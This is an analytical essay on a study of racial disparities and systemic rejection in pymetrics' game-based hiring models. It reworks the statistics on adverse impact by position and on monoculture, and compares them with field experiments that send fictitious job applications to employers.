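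The law as adopted in 2024 set these duties to begin on 2 August 2026, the date Bommasani and colleagues gave in their May 2026 paper. But in November 2025 the European Commission had proposed postponing the duties for systems of this kind until as late as 2 December 2027. The proposal needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, and it would change the timetable but not the classification of hiring systems as high-risk.

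## Position-by-position results from 4 million real applications

Pymetrics publicly released averages and merged totals from the audits it commissioned or carried out. For the study by Bommasani and colleagues, it provided a file with one row per application. Each row lists the applicant's identifier, the position, the employer, the model and its score, and, for some applicants, race, gender and country. The file covers 4,197,168 applications from 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

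Just over half of the employers have annual revenues above $5 billion, and 55% are in North America. Most of the jobs are white-collar, but one application in eight was for work as a hand labourer or material mover. The file contains 555 models, each of which screened applicants for about three positions on average.

Under the data agreement, which the paper reprints, pymetrics had 30 days to read a draft before publication and could have confidential information removed, but it could not veto the findings. If the findings were negative, pymetrics could start fixing the problem and have the paper describe its efforts, but the paper describes none. The National Science Foundation and a Stanford fellowship helped pay for the research, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias* (2026).

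The agreement also barred the researchers from sharing the data and required them to delete everything within 24 hours of their access ending. According to the paper, access was due to end on 31 December 2025. Unless the company extended that date, nobody outside the company can now rerun the analysis.

### Whose race is on record

About 60% of the applicants have no race on record. Many of them may never have been asked, because employers decide whether pymetrics can collect demographic data. Of all applicants, 16.8% reported being Asian, 14.2% White, 3.6% Black and 3.0% Hispanic. The researchers had no names from which to guess race and did not try to fill in the missing data.

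Bommasani and colleagues tested a position only if at least 30 of its applicants had reported their race. Of the 1,746 positions, this left 883 for Asian applicants, 877 for White, 772 for Black and 748 for Hispanic applicants. They expect their results to understate the total amount of adverse impact, since they could not count affected people of unknown race or test the remaining positions. They are right about the total, but the percentage of positions with adverse impact could be higher or lower among those they didn't test, especially if employers that let pymetrics ask about race differ from those that don't.

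Many of the applicants lived outside the United States. No country is recorded for 54% of applicants, while 16% listed the United States, 6.6% India and 3.3% the United Kingdom. Among those with a known country, about 35% lived in the US. The most common city in the data is London. The 221,000 applicants in India could alone make up more than a third of the Asian group.

Bana told Smith that some positions in earlier research on pymetrics were overseas and may not have fallen under US employment law. The same must be true of many positions in this study, and the paper does not report the US ones separately. The four-fifths rule can still measure disparity in London or Mumbai, but the number of positions where a US court could apply it is unknown.

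### Adverse impact at separate positions

Across all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of applications from White applicants, 56.8% from Hispanic applicants, 53.3% from Asian applicants and 52.5% from Black applicants. Dividing the last three rates by the White rate gives impact ratios of 0.97, 0.91 and 0.90. A pooled test therefore shows a gap but no adverse impact, which matches what the vendor had published.

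The researchers then compared the groups within each position, using the group with the highest selection rate there as the reference. They counted adverse impact with and without the Benjamini-Hochberg correction for testing many positions. The last two columns use the corrected counts.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact, uncorrected | Adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions | Shortfall in recommendations |
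|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.62%) | 25.87% | 11,513 |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.32%) | 14.74% | 29,320 |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) | 1.56% | 647 |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) | 0.82% | 1,519 |

The 10.62% is 82 of the 772 positions tested for Black applicants. The Financial Times' *AI tools lead to ‘clear racial disparities’ in job hiring* reported it as one in ten of the positions in the data set, but the data set has 1,746 positions, and 82 is less than 5% of them.

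Black applicants sent 39,986 applications, or 25.87% of their total, to positions with adverse impact against them. Counted by person, 30.70% of Black applicants and 18.53% of Asian applicants applied to at least one position with adverse impact against their own group. Stanford HAI and Stanford University both mistakenly report the shares of applications, 26% and 15%, as shares of applicants.

A tenth of the positions received a quarter of Black applicants' applications because those positions were large. They averaged 488 applications from Black applicants, compared with at most about 166 at the other tested positions. This difference in size is partly a result of the test, because the same gap is more likely to reach statistical significance where more people apply.

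If the models had recommended Black applicants at the top group's rate, 29 more of every 100 applications they sent to these positions would have passed. For Asian applicants, the average gap was 25 percentage points. As HR Dive pointed out, Asian applicants had the largest shortfall in number of applications, but they also sent about five times as many applications as Black applicants. As a share of all the applications each group sent, the shortfall was 3.75% for Asian applicants and 7.45% for Black applicants.

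### Two impact ratios that look alike

The paper also reports an "aggregate impact ratio" of 0.839 for Black applicants, which is a different measure from the pooled ratio of 0.90. If it were the ratio of pooled rates, the figure for White applicants would be exactly 1, because they have the highest pooled rate, but the paper reports 0.962.

The figure appears to be an average of the ratios at separate positions. The paper calls it a "microaverage across positions", which suggests that positions with more applications count for more. The paper's results by occupation also make a plain average over positions unlikely. Weighting each occupation's ratio by its number of positions gives 0.843 for Black applicants and 0.914 for Hispanic applicants, while the overall figures are 0.839 and 0.916, and rounding cannot explain differences of that size.

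The average is lower than the pooled ratio partly because the reference group changes. The pooled ratio compares Black applicants with White applicants, while the average compares them with whichever group did best in each position. White applicants' own average on that measure is 0.962. Dividing 0.839 by 0.962 gives about 0.87, a rough estimate of how Black applicants did against White applicants within positions. By this estimate, the change of reference group explains about half of the difference between 0.90 and 0.84.

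The rest may be a composition effect. If Black applicants applied more often to positions where the model recommended a large share of all applicants, their pooled rate would rise without any change in how each model treated them. The weighting could also contribute. For Asian applicants, the same division gives 0.90, close to their pooled ratio of 0.91, which leaves less to explain.

The lower figure, 0.839, also passes the four-fifths rule, so an auditor who averaged over positions instead of pooling rates would still report no adverse impact, although 82 positions had it.

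### Gender, and race combined with gender

The models' pooled selection rates were similar for men (55.7%) and women (55.1%). After correction, 17 of the nearly 1,000 positions tested showed adverse impact against women, and one showed adverse impact against men.

Splitting each racial group by gender produced larger numbers:

| Group | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact, corrected | Share of the group's applications that went to these positions |
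|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 53.0% | 56 (8.5%) | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 71 (9.7%) | 35.4% |
| Asian women | 51.9% | 57 (6.7%) | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 45 (5.2%) | 19.5% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 8 (1.2%) | 2.7% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 9 (1.3%) | 4.3% |
| White women | 58.2% | 3 (0.4%) | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 4 (0.5%) | 0.9% |

Half of the Black women in the data applied to at least one position with adverse impact against Black women. The shares of 43.8% and 35.4% are well above the 25.87% for Black applicants as a whole, though the pooled rates hardly differ.

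Some of that increase probably comes from comparing each group with the highest of eight rates instead of four when race and gender are combined, because chance inflates the highest of eight more. The combined groups are also smaller, which pushes the figure down by making it harder for a gap to reach significance. The paper does not estimate either effect, so I would put less weight on the 43.8% than on the 25.87%.

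### Results by occupation

Bommasani and colleagues also grouped the positions by the US government's occupation codes. The ratios in the table are the paper's averages over positions, and the counts of positions with adverse impact are derived from the paper's corrected percentages.

| Occupation | Black: ratio | Black: positions | Asian: ratio | Asian: positions | White: ratio | White: positions |
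|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Management | 0.873 | 5 of 34 | 0.897 | 0 of 36 | 0.956 | 0 of 39 |
| Business and finance | 0.834 | 16 of 115 | 0.876 | 10 of 140 | 0.979 | 0 of 140 |
| Computing and mathematics | 0.809 | 8 of 48 | 0.847 | 7 of 61 | 0.990 | 1 of 53 |
| Architecture and engineering | 0.646 | 2 of 8 | 0.790 | 1 of 10 | 0.986 | 0 of 12 |
| Legal | 0.821 | 2 of 11 | 0.816 | 1 of 12 | 0.859 | 0 of 12 |
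| Sales | 0.937 | 2 of 64 | 0.874 | 1 of 68 | 0.951 | 0 of 82 |
| Office support | 0.828 | 3 of 41 | 0.810 | 2 of 43 | 0.981 | 0 of 43 |
| Other occupations | 0.843 | 0 of 26 | 0.927 | 1 of 28 | 0.906 | 0 of 27 |
| No code | 0.838 | 44 of 425 | 0.875 | 24 of 485 | 0.957 | 3 of 469 |

Architecture and engineering is the only occupation group with average ratios below 0.8, and it has very few positions. In business and finance, the averages for Black and Asian applicants pass the four-fifths rule, even though 16 positions show adverse impact against Black applicants and 10 against Asian applicants. Averaging within an occupation therefore hides most of the affected positions. More than half of the positions tested for Black applicants have no occupation code, which limits what can be learned from the table about particular kinds of work.

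### Cancellation or dilution

Bana said the data roughly follow the warehouse and finance example, in which opposite biases cancel. The published tables give little support for this, because dilution is enough to explain why the pooled test found no adverse impact.

The shortfall at the 82 positions equals 7.45% of all applications from Black applicants. Suppose White applicants were the top group at those positions, the models treated Black and White applicants alike everywhere else, and both groups applied to the same mix of positions. The pooled rate for Black applicants would then be about 7.45 points below the White rate of 58.3%, a ratio of 0.87. The pooled test would find no adverse impact, even though no position favoured Black applicants. The ratio would fall below 0.8 only if gaps of the same size affected about 40% of Black applicants' applications instead of 26%.

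The actual pooled gap for Black applicants is 5.8 points, so something offsets part of the shortfall. This could be positions that favoured Black applicants or a composition effect. The shortfall may also overstate the gap with White applicants if some of it was measured against Asian or Hispanic applicants, in positions where they were the top group. Asian applicants' shortfall is 3.75 points, which is less than their pooled gap of 5 points, so no offset is needed. Smaller gaps in the same direction, or composition, could account for the difference.

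Strong disparities in the opposite direction are rare. Four positions show adverse impact against White applicants, with a shortfall equal to 0.24% of White applicants' applications. The paper does not identify which group did best in those positions. One of the four is in computing, and the other three have no occupation code. None is in the "other occupations" row, which would include coded warehouse labouring jobs. Black applicants have a lower average ratio than White applicants in every row. Asian applicants fit the warehouse example a little better, since their average ratio is higher than White applicants' in "other occupations" and well below it in finance.

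These tables would barely show weaker offsets, because an impact ratio cannot exceed 1. If a model recommended 70% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, the ratios would be 1 and 0.86, and the position would not count as having adverse impact against anyone. Many such positions could together offset several points. Bana had access to the full data, so her description may draw on results that are not in the paper.

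A table of applicants and recommendations by group for every position would settle the question. Readers could use it to calculate the gap between Black and White applicants at each position, with its sign, and separate the within-position part of the pooled gap from the composition part. Even two sums would help, one of the gaps where Black applicants did worse than White applicants and one of the gaps where they did better. Until these figures appear, dilution is the better-supported explanation, though some cancellation is possible for Black applicants.

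### How much chance could explain

The reference is the highest of several observed rates, so even a fair tool would produce average ratios below 1 by chance. The tested positions received on average about 890 applications from Asian applicants, 730 from White applicants, 200 from Black applicants and 180 from Hispanic applicants. If a model's underlying selection rate were 55% for all four groups at a position of that size, each group's ratio would average about 0.95. The White figure of 0.962 is close to this, so it is weak evidence that other groups truly did better than White applicants at many positions. The Black figure of 0.839 is much lower. The comparison is rough because positions varied greatly in size.

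Hispanic and Black people applied in similar numbers, so chance should affect the results for both groups about equally. Before correction, 46 positions showed adverse impact against Hispanic applicants and 136 showed it against Black applicants. After correction, the counts were 6 and 82. Chance in the choice of reference group cannot plausibly explain that difference.

The 82 positions may represent fewer than 82 models, because one biased model that screened applicants for three positions could add three to the count. The paper does not report the number of models. Shared models would not reduce the number of applicants affected, but the vendor might be able to correct several positions by replacing one model.

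### What the disparities do not establish

The researchers had no data on job performance or model accuracy. They didn't need it to find adverse impact, which can be enough to start an investigation, but it would matter if an employer defended a model as serving a legitimate business purpose. A plaintiff would then need to point to a less discriminatory alternative, and the researchers could not tell whether pymetrics had one because they did not see how it chose among possible models.

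The cause of the disparities is also unknown. Dan Jurafsky, one of the researchers, told Stanford University, "We can't fix a disparity if we don't know what's causing it." Bana conjectures that the cause may lie in the games or in the employees used as training examples. Another possibility is that the applicants for a job differed from the past players on whom pymetrics tested its models.

If applicants differed from past players, that would help explain how models that had passed a fairness test could later show adverse impact. In *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, Raghavan and Kim (2024) distinguish between courts, which use such tests to ask whether an existing practice has caused a disadvantage, and developers, who use them as a target when building a model. pymetrics used the four-fifths rule as a target, with data from past players. Bommasani and colleagues later used it to check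 for adverse impact among the actual applicants.

The size of the harm would depend on how employers used the labels. A recruiter who often interviewed people labeled "do not recommend" would reduce it. A client that split the recommended applicants into "recommend" and "highly recommend", and interviewed only the upper tier, could have had a larger or smaller disparity than the one the researchers measured. In some studies they cite, algorithmic advice helped employers find better or less traditional candidates, but in another, human judgments combined with algorithmic advice were more discriminatory than human judgments alone.

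The results come from one vendor's games and may not hold for tools that score CVs or interviews.

### Responses from the vendor and from statisticians

Harver, which owns pymetrics, did not respond to the Financial Times or to Fortune (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Largest study of AI hiring algorithms to date finds ‘clear racial disparities’*). Marketplace could not reach pymetrics before publishing *AI hiring tools can be biased, new study finds*. Neither a later reply from the company nor a reanalysis by independent statisticians appears to be public as of early December 2026.

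Harver could answer several of the open questions without revealing its models. It could publish the counts for each position with the employers' names removed, report the results for US positions alone, and say whether it has changed or withdrawn the models behind the 82 positions.

### Audits for each position

Bommasani and colleagues recommend that regulators and auditors measure adverse impact at each position. Rishi Bommasani told Smith that vendors should do this for each of their models and that employers should ask for the results when they buy a tool. In an interview with HRD, Bana advised employers to write the requirement into their contracts, with selection rates "broken out by position and demographic group".

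The advice is sound, but a pass or fail for each position is not enough. Half of the positions in the pymetrics data had too few applicants of known race, or none, and a position with few applicants can pass because the test is too weak to detect a gap. An auditor could also report results for each model, which would combine about three positions on average while still testing a single scoring procedure. Both sets of results should include the estimated gaps and their uncertainty.

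Bana also recommended that employers regularly advance a small random sample of applicants whom the tool would have rejected, and link their screening results to records of their later performance. If those applicants do as well as the others, she said, the tool is "generating artificial scarcity". Such a trial would address the study's largest gap, the lack of any measure of job performance. But a small sample may not be enough, because an employer would need about 350 hires in each group to detect a difference between success rates of 70% and 60% four times out of five. Few employers hire that many people for one job, so a vendor might have to coordinate the trial across its clients, again with results for each model.

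### Access for researchers

The study depended on a vendor's willingness to share its records, and Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may make other vendors less willing. Companies might also stop collecting data on race, which would make the disparities impossible to measure. The researchers therefore ask legislators to consider requiring companies to give researchers access to data, as the European Union's Digital Services Act does for online platforms with at least 45 million EU users.

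A hiring law would need a different threshold. pymetrics screened 3.4 million people worldwide in four years, far below the 45 million threshold, yet its models affected applications at 156 employers. The number of employers served or applications screened would be a better measure. Legislators would also have to protect applicants' privacy, since researchers need to link each person's applications across companies.

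Bommasani and colleagues suggest that US agencies could use their existing investigative powers to obtain vendors' data. The EEOC is unlikely to do so under the present administration's policy on disparate impact. A state legislature, or a court hearing a lawsuit, may be more likely to order the disclosure of a second data set of this kind.

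## Whether the same applicants were rejected everywhere

To find out whether the pymetrics models kept rejecting the same people, Bommasani and colleagues grouped applicants by how many positions they had applied to. Within each group they calculated the observed rate of systemic rejection, the share of people whom the models labeled "do not recommend" at every position. For people who applied to exactly four positions, the rate was 10%. (HR Dive gave this as the rate for people with "at least four" applications, which is a larger group.)

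Some people will be rejected for four positions by chance, even if the four models have nothing in common. The 10% should therefore be compared with the rate expected by chance.

### The independence baseline

The method comes from *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023), a study of commercial AI services that classify speech, faces and text. On one set of spoken digits, three services misclassified 22%, 26% and 47% of the recordings. If their errors were unrelated, all three would fail on 2.7% of the recordings (0.22 × 0.26 × 0.47), but all three failed on 12.9%.

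If hiring decisions were independent, a person's chance of being rejected everywhere would be the product of the rejection rates of the positions they applied to. For example, if three positions reject 30%, 40% and 60% of their applicants, then 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 7.2% of the people who applied to all three would be rejected by all three. Bommasani and colleagues calculate this chance for each applicant's own set of positions, then average over everyone who sent the same number of applications. The full calculation also gives the chances of one, two or more recommendations. It uses the Poisson-binomial distribution, which describes the number of successes in independent trials with different chances of success.

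The baseline is calculated from the positions each person applied to, so it accounts for people who apply mainly to selective jobs. Suppose half of all applicants try two positions that each reject 20%, and the other half try two that each reject 60%. If decisions were independent, 4% of the first half and 36% of the second half would be rejected from both positions, which averages 20%. Squaring the overall rejection rate of 40% would underestimate this as 16%.

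A rough estimate needs only the average rejection rate of 41.8%. Four independent decisions at that rate would reject about 3% of applicants everywhere (0.418⁴), less than a third of the observed 10%. The estimate is sensitive to the rate, though. Bommasani and colleagues also describe the pass rate as approximately 50%, which would raise the estimate to 6%. For independent decisions to produce 10%, each position would have to reject 56% of its applicants.

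### The results and the people behind them

The observed rate of systemic rejection was above the baseline for every number of applications. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were rejected from all of them. If the ten decisions were independent, about 0.02% would be rejected from all ten at a rejection rate of 41.8%, or 0.1% at a rate of 50%. Systemic rejection became rarer as people applied to more positions, but more slowly than the baseline predicts.

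These results rest on far fewer people than the 3.4 million in the file. About 84% of applicants applied only once, so their records can't show repeated rejection. Of the 534,180 who applied more than once, 69% applied exactly twice. The 10% figure comes from 35,712 people, about 3,600 of whom were rejected everywhere. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten positions, so the 4% is about 21 people, and the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2.6% to 6.1%. That range is still far above the baseline, but people who apply to ten pymetrics positions are too unusual to represent job seekers in general.

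Bommasani and colleagues tested the overall difference with a chi-squared statistic. For each group, it squares the difference between the observed and expected numbers of people, divides by the expected number, and adds up the results. The total was 18,481, which rules out chance. On the rough figures, the people with four applications would contribute about 5,600 of this.

In a sample this large, even a small effect would give a high value, so the difference between 10% and 3 to 6% is a better measure of how much correlated decisions matter to applicants.

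*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, measured the effect as the observed rate divided by the expected rate. On the rough figures, with a 41.8% rejection rate, this ratio is about 3 for four applications and nearly 250 for ten, although the gap between the two rates shrinks from 7 to 4 percentage points. At a 50% rejection rate, the ratio for ten applications drops to about 41. Because the ratio is so sensitive to the assumed rejection rate, it is a poor guide to the size of the problem.

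### Who applies again, and to which models

Even when decisions are independent, the share of applicants rejected everywhere can also exceed the baseline if rejected people are more likely to keep applying. Suppose 1,000 people apply for a job that rejects half of them. Of the 500 it rejects, 150 later apply for a second job, compared with 50 of the 500 it recommends. The second job also rejects half of its applicants, independently of the first, so 75 of the 200 people who applied for both are rejected twice. That is 37.5%, while the baseline calculated from each job's overall rejection rate is 25%.

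For this to explain the whole excess at four applications, rejected applicants would have to be roughly 1.4 to 2.3 times as likely to apply again as recommended ones, depending on whether positions have a rejection rate of 50% or 41.8%. At ten applications, they would have to be about three to five times as likely. The lower figures are believable, but the higher ones are less so, because most people pymetrics recommends do not get the job either and have almost as much reason to keep looking.

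The same model may also have assessed some applicants more than once. Forty-two models served more than one employer, and 142 of the 12,090 possible pairs of employers shared a model. Very few people applied to two employers through the same model, so Bommasani and colleagues conclude that full monoculture had a limited effect in these data. They add that they may have missed some sharing, because they identified models by ID number and one model could have several ID numbers.

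But the rates count positions rather than employers, and the 1,746 positions used only 555 models. Someone who applied for two openings at one bank may have received the same model's result twice. If 18% of the people with four applications had sent all four to positions that used the same model, that alone would raise the systemic rejection rate from 3% to 10%. The paper does not report how many people did this.

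### Scoring every applicant with every model

A simulation by Bommasani and colleagues avoids both complications, because it counts each model once and nobody's results depend on whether they chose to apply again. Since pymetrics models are deterministic, the company could calculate the label that any applicant would have received from any model. The researchers picked 1,000 applicants at random and asked pymetrics to score them with all 495 applicable models. Pymetrics could produce results for only 939 of the applicants because its infrastructure had changed.

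None of the 939 people failed with every model. The least successful applicant received 52 recommendations, or 11% of the possible total. This suggests that people in the real data who failed everywhere they applied could have passed somewhere else.

The count of 52 recommendations is also a sign of how much the models agree. If each model independently recommended half of the applicants, a typical person would receive about 248 recommendations, and the person with the fewest among 939 would probably still receive more than 200. Someone with 52 recommendations has about a one-in-three chance of being rejected by all of ten randomly chosen models, and about a 6% chance of being rejected by all of 25.

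No real applicant would be assessed by all 495 models, because many are for jobs in other countries or professions. The researchers therefore also defined a "connected set" of jobs that a person might plausibly have tried. For a woman who applied only for an analyst job at a bank, the connected set contains the model for that job and every other model that assessed at least one person the bank's model also assessed. On average, the sampled applicants had actually been assessed by 1.23 models, and their connected sets contained 145.

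The researchers then drew models at random from each person's connected set. It took 25 models to bring systemic rejection below 0.1%, compared with 10 under the independence baseline. Each additional application reduced the rate by about a quarter, instead of the roughly one half expected under independence. The models' decisions therefore agree more than independent decisions would, even without repeat verdicts from a single model or selective reapplication.

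The figure of 25 applications is less useful as advice. Only 19 people in the data sent 20 or more applications to pymetrics positions in four years, although they may have applied to many other jobs. The threshold also depends heavily on the few least successful people, since 0.1% of 939 is less than one person. The connected set can include very different jobs, because one person who applied to both a warehouse and a bank is enough to link their models. If real applicants choose more similar jobs, and models for similar jobs agree more, applicants would need more than 25 applications to be equally safe from rejection everywhere.

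Applicants who passed the screening would still only be in the pool that a recruiter might consider. In the interview with Smith, Bana advised job seekers to apply across different roles and industries, because more applications through identical screening "won't generate new evaluations".

### Why different models might agree

The most direct cause is the reuse of stored gameplay. One bad session counts against an applicant with every model for the next 330 days, whereas taking a separate test each time would give them a new chance.

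The shared database of negative examples is another likely cause. If someone plays much like the typical person in it, every model will tend to classify them as a negative example, whatever the job. The positive examples may also be similar across employers, since analysts at one bank probably play much like analysts at another.

pymetrics also built its models in much the same way. In the code that Wilson and colleagues audited, the company's data scientists started from a common template and used 64 features of gameplay. They trained each model as a support vector machine, a method that looks for the boundary that best separates two classes of examples. With so few features and one method, two models have limited room to differ, although they can give a feature very different weights.

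Models that rank applicants only somewhat alike can produce the observed result. Suppose applicants' scores follow bell curves and the scores from any two models have the same correlation, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical rankings. If each model rejects half the applicants, a correlation of about 0.15 is enough for four models to all reject the same 10%. If each rejects 41.8%, the correlation has to be about 0.35.

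Applicants' real suitability could also create a correlation of that size. Someone who concentrates poorly and learns slowly may be a weak candidate for most jobs, so four unrelated employers with accurate tests would often reject the same people. *Picking on the Same Person* gives the example of law firms, which can all justifiably reject would-be lawyers who have not passed the bar exam.

### What the baseline cannot separate

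The independence baseline treats everyone who applies to a position as having the same chance. It therefore registers an excess whenever some people are more likely to fail than others, whatever the reason. Toups and colleagues show this with a model that divides cases into hard and easy ones. Applied to hiring, the "hard" cases are people whom most positions reject. The middle columns of the table compare two imaginary groups of applicants, both with an average rejection rate of about 42%:

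| Positions applied to | Everyone has a 41.8% chance of rejection | 15% of people have an 87% chance, the rest 34% | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3.1% | 9.7% | 10% |
| 10 | 0.02% | 3.7% | 4% |

The third column nearly matches the observed rates, although it assumes that each position's decision is independent once a person's chance of rejection is fixed. The rates would be the same whether the 15% are people who would do badly in most jobs or capable people whose gameplay produces the same error in all pymetrics models.

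Toups and colleagues knew about this limitation when they chose the baseline. They argue that things are hard only for a particular person or type of model, so a baseline adjusted for difficulty would have to specify which one. They also point out that being rejected everywhere has the same consequences for a person whatever the cause. That is a good reason to measure systemic rejection, but an employer or regulator that wants to reduce it still needs to know the cause. More varied software would help people whom one vendor misjudges but do little for people whom any accurate test would reject.

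A more sophisticated analysis of the same records would not solve the problem. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) prove that independent decisions can reproduce any pattern of agreement between models, provided the analyst allows for enough hidden differences between cases. They also reanalysed 72 language models' answers to 14,042 exam questions. When the analysis allowed only for each model's accuracy, the models seemed to agree far more often than independent models would. Once it also allowed for some questions being harder than others, most of the excess disappeared, and some of it became slightly negative.

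But such an adjustment can hide a real monoculture. When Jo and colleagues estimated difficulty from a set of very similar models, the models appeared unrelated because the analysis attributed their shared mistakes to hard cases. The same would happen if researchers estimated applicants' suitability from pymetrics' own scores. Anyone whom all the models rejected would count as unsuitable, and the results would not show the effect of the models' shared design.

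An outside measure of difficulty can partly separate the causes. Toups and colleagues compared two AI models that diagnose skin lesions with two dermatologists, using biopsies as the correct answer. The models failed together about as often as the baseline predicts on the 356 images that both doctors classified correctly, but more often on the 155 that both doctors got wrong. Difficulty seems to explain part of the agreement, though the sample is small. The two doctors also agreed more than the two models did, so human decisions can be correlated too.

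Checking whether the models rejected the right people would require a record of how people performed in the job, which Bommasani and colleagues did not have. Unrelated vendors could also assess the same applicants. If people who fail with every pymetrics model usually pass elsewhere, pymetrics' design is the more likely cause of their rejections.

The vendor could also run a partial test on its own records, since some applicants presumably played the games again after their results expired. If two models' results for a person agree less when the models score different sessions than when they score the same one, the stored data are part of the cause of the agreement. Any agreement that remains across sessions would have to come from something more lasting, such as the person's abilities or the way the models weight the games.

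Bommasani and colleagues say their findings support the claim that dependence on a single vendor "yields homogeneous outcomes". The findings are consistent with that claim, and the company's stored data and common methods make it plausible. But the study does not compare how the same people fared with several vendors. Its main comparison is with an experiment that sent fictitious applications to large employers, where systemic rejection stayed close to the baseline.

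### Equal selection rates and systemic rejection

Systemic rejection can be common in a market where every position passes a fairness test. Suppose four Black applicants (B1 to B4) and four White applicants (W1 to W4) all apply for the same three jobs:

| | Job 1 recommends | Job 2 recommends | Job 3 recommends | Impact ratio for Black applicants at each job | Rejected everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
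| Market A | B1, B2, W1, W2 | B1, B2, W1, W2 | B1, B2, W1, W2 | 1.0 | B3, B4, W3, W4 |
| Market B | B1, B2, W1, W2 | B3, B4, W3, W4 | B1, B3, W1, W3 | 1.0 | Nobody |
| Market C | B1, B2 and all White applicants | B3, B4 and all White applicants | B1, B3 and all White applicants | 0.5 | Nobody |

In market A, half of each group is recommended for each job, but half of all applicants are rejected for all three. If the three decisions were independent, we would expect only one applicant in eight to be rejected every time. Market B has the same selection rates, but everyone is recommended at least once. In market C, Black applicants are recommended for every job at half the rate of White applicants, but again nobody is rejected for all three. A test for systemic rejection would flag only market A, so it would miss the racial disparity in market C, which is the only market a position-level fairness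 test would flag.

*Picking on the Same Person* found a similar difference in models trained on US census data to predict employment, income and health insurance. The models' failures hardly overlapped more than expected when the researchers compared racial groups, but the overlap was clearly larger when they followed individuals. Averaging over a racial group can hide the people whom every model gets wrong.

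The two problems can still combine if models agree more about one group than another, as in the work of Castera and colleagues. The pymetrics records could have been used to test for this, but Bommasani and colleagues report systemic rejection only for applicants as a whole, so it is unknown whether Black or Asian applicants were more likely to be rejected everywhere.

### Monitoring vendors and job markets

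No employer can detect systemic rejection from its own files. Toups and colleagues add that no single company is responsible for the overall result, so none has much reason to act alone. Bommasani and colleagues therefore address their proposals to government agencies.

The researchers want agencies to monitor how often job seekers are rejected everywhere they apply, and they give three reasons existing tools are inadequate. Discrimination law covers characteristics such as race, sex and age, but people who are rejected everywhere may have none of these in common. US employers with at least 100 staff file reports with the EEOC, but these contain anonymous totals for employees, so an agency cannot use them to trace an applicant from one company to another. Standard measures of market concentration do not capture how similar employers' hiring decisions are.

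The third reason is strong because a measure based on market share would treat pymetrics as a single vendor whether its 555 models agreed completely or not at all. It would also treat two vendors as separate even if both had built their products on the same language model. Stanford HAI's summary of the study suggests that systemic rejection may become more likely as one vendor dominates an industry. This is a reasonable hypothesis, but the study cannot test it because it covers one vendor and does not show how rejection changes as a vendor's market share grows.

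Where privacy rules prevent agencies from linking applications, Bommasani and colleagues suggest using surveys of unemployment and the length of job searches, such as the government's Current Population Survey. Longer searches could be a warning sign, but they also have many other causes, including a weak economy. Alternatively, the researchers suggest that agencies obtain vendors' records, which would be much more informative because a vendor can already follow applicants across its clients. Those records would still not identify people rejected by several vendors' systems.

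They also recommend that agencies find out how common algorithmic monoculture is, because its effects could extend beyond rejected applicants. An outage at a vendor as large as HireVue could delay hiring at many employers at once, including federal agencies. Competition law bars employers from agreeing among themselves on what to pay, but competitors that pool their data to train one vendor's models might compete less for workers without any explicit agreement. The pymetrics study did not examine wages or competition, so agencies would still need to investigate whether this happens.

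## Field experiments with fictitious applicants

Real applicants differ in more than race and sex, so researchers cannot tell from a gap in selection rates at a pymetrics position what caused it. Correspondence studies avoid this problem by sending applications from invented people to real employers and counting how often the employers reply. A computer gives each application a name that most readers would associate with one race and sex. It picks the name independently of the rest of the CV, so the groups have equally good work histories on average. A difference in reply rates too large to be chance must therefore come from how employers respond to the names.

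Random assignment also removes the composition effect. If every job receives as many applications with Black names as with White names, the groups cannot differ in where they apply. The pooled gap then comes entirely from gaps within jobs, which can still cancel or dilute each other.

This method covers only an employer's first reply, and it measures reactions to names, which pymetrics models never receive. It can therefore test whether opposite biases offset each other in real hiring, but not whether a vendor's models produce such biases.

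### A thousand applications per firm

Kline, Rose and Walters ran the largest study of this kind, *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022). Between October 2019 and April 2021, they sent 83,643 applications to 11,114 entry-level jobs at 108 large US firms. They aimed for 125 jobs per firm, each in a different county, and eight applications per job. They sent the applications in pairs, one with a distinctively Black name and one with a distinctively White name.

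Within 30 days, employers contacted 25.1% of the applicants with White names and 23.0% of those with Black names. Adjusted for other traits on the CV, the gap is 2.1 percentage points. The impact ratio is 0.92, so a pooled four-fifths test would find no adverse impact.

Earlier US experiments typically found that White applicants received 36% more callbacks, compared with 9% in this one. Kline and colleagues attribute much of the difference to their high overall contact rate, since some other recent studies found similar gaps in percentage points. Very large firms may also discriminate less than small ones.

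### Separating real differences from noise

Even if all 108 firms treated names identically, their observed gaps would differ by chance, so a ranking of firms by raw gap would partly reflect luck. With 500 applications per group, a contact rate of 24%, and independent replies, chance alone would give a firm's gap a standard deviation of about 2.7 percentage points.

Kline and colleagues therefore remove the expected noise by subtracting the average squared standard error from the variance of the observed gaps between firms. If the observed gaps had a standard deviation of 3.8 points and each gap had a standard error of 2.7, the underlying standard deviation would be √(3.8² − 2.7²), or about 2.7 points.

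Comparing jobs is another way to understand this correction. The chance error in the gap at a firm's Ohio job is unrelated to the error at its Texas job. If the two gaps still tend to be large together, the firm's jobs must have something in common. The researchers repeated the calculation comparing only across states, and then only across periods, and got similar results for both race and gender. The differences between firms are therefore fairly stable across places and over time.

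### Opposite gender gaps that cancel

The results for race and gender have very different shapes:

| | Race | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| Average gap in contact rates | 2.1 points in favour of White names | 0.02 points in favour of female names, indistinguishable from zero |
| Standard deviation between firms, after removing noise | 1.9 points | 2.7 points |
| Test that no firm disfavours one group | White names: p = 1.00; Black names: p below 0.01 | Male names: p below 0.01; female names: p = 0.05 |
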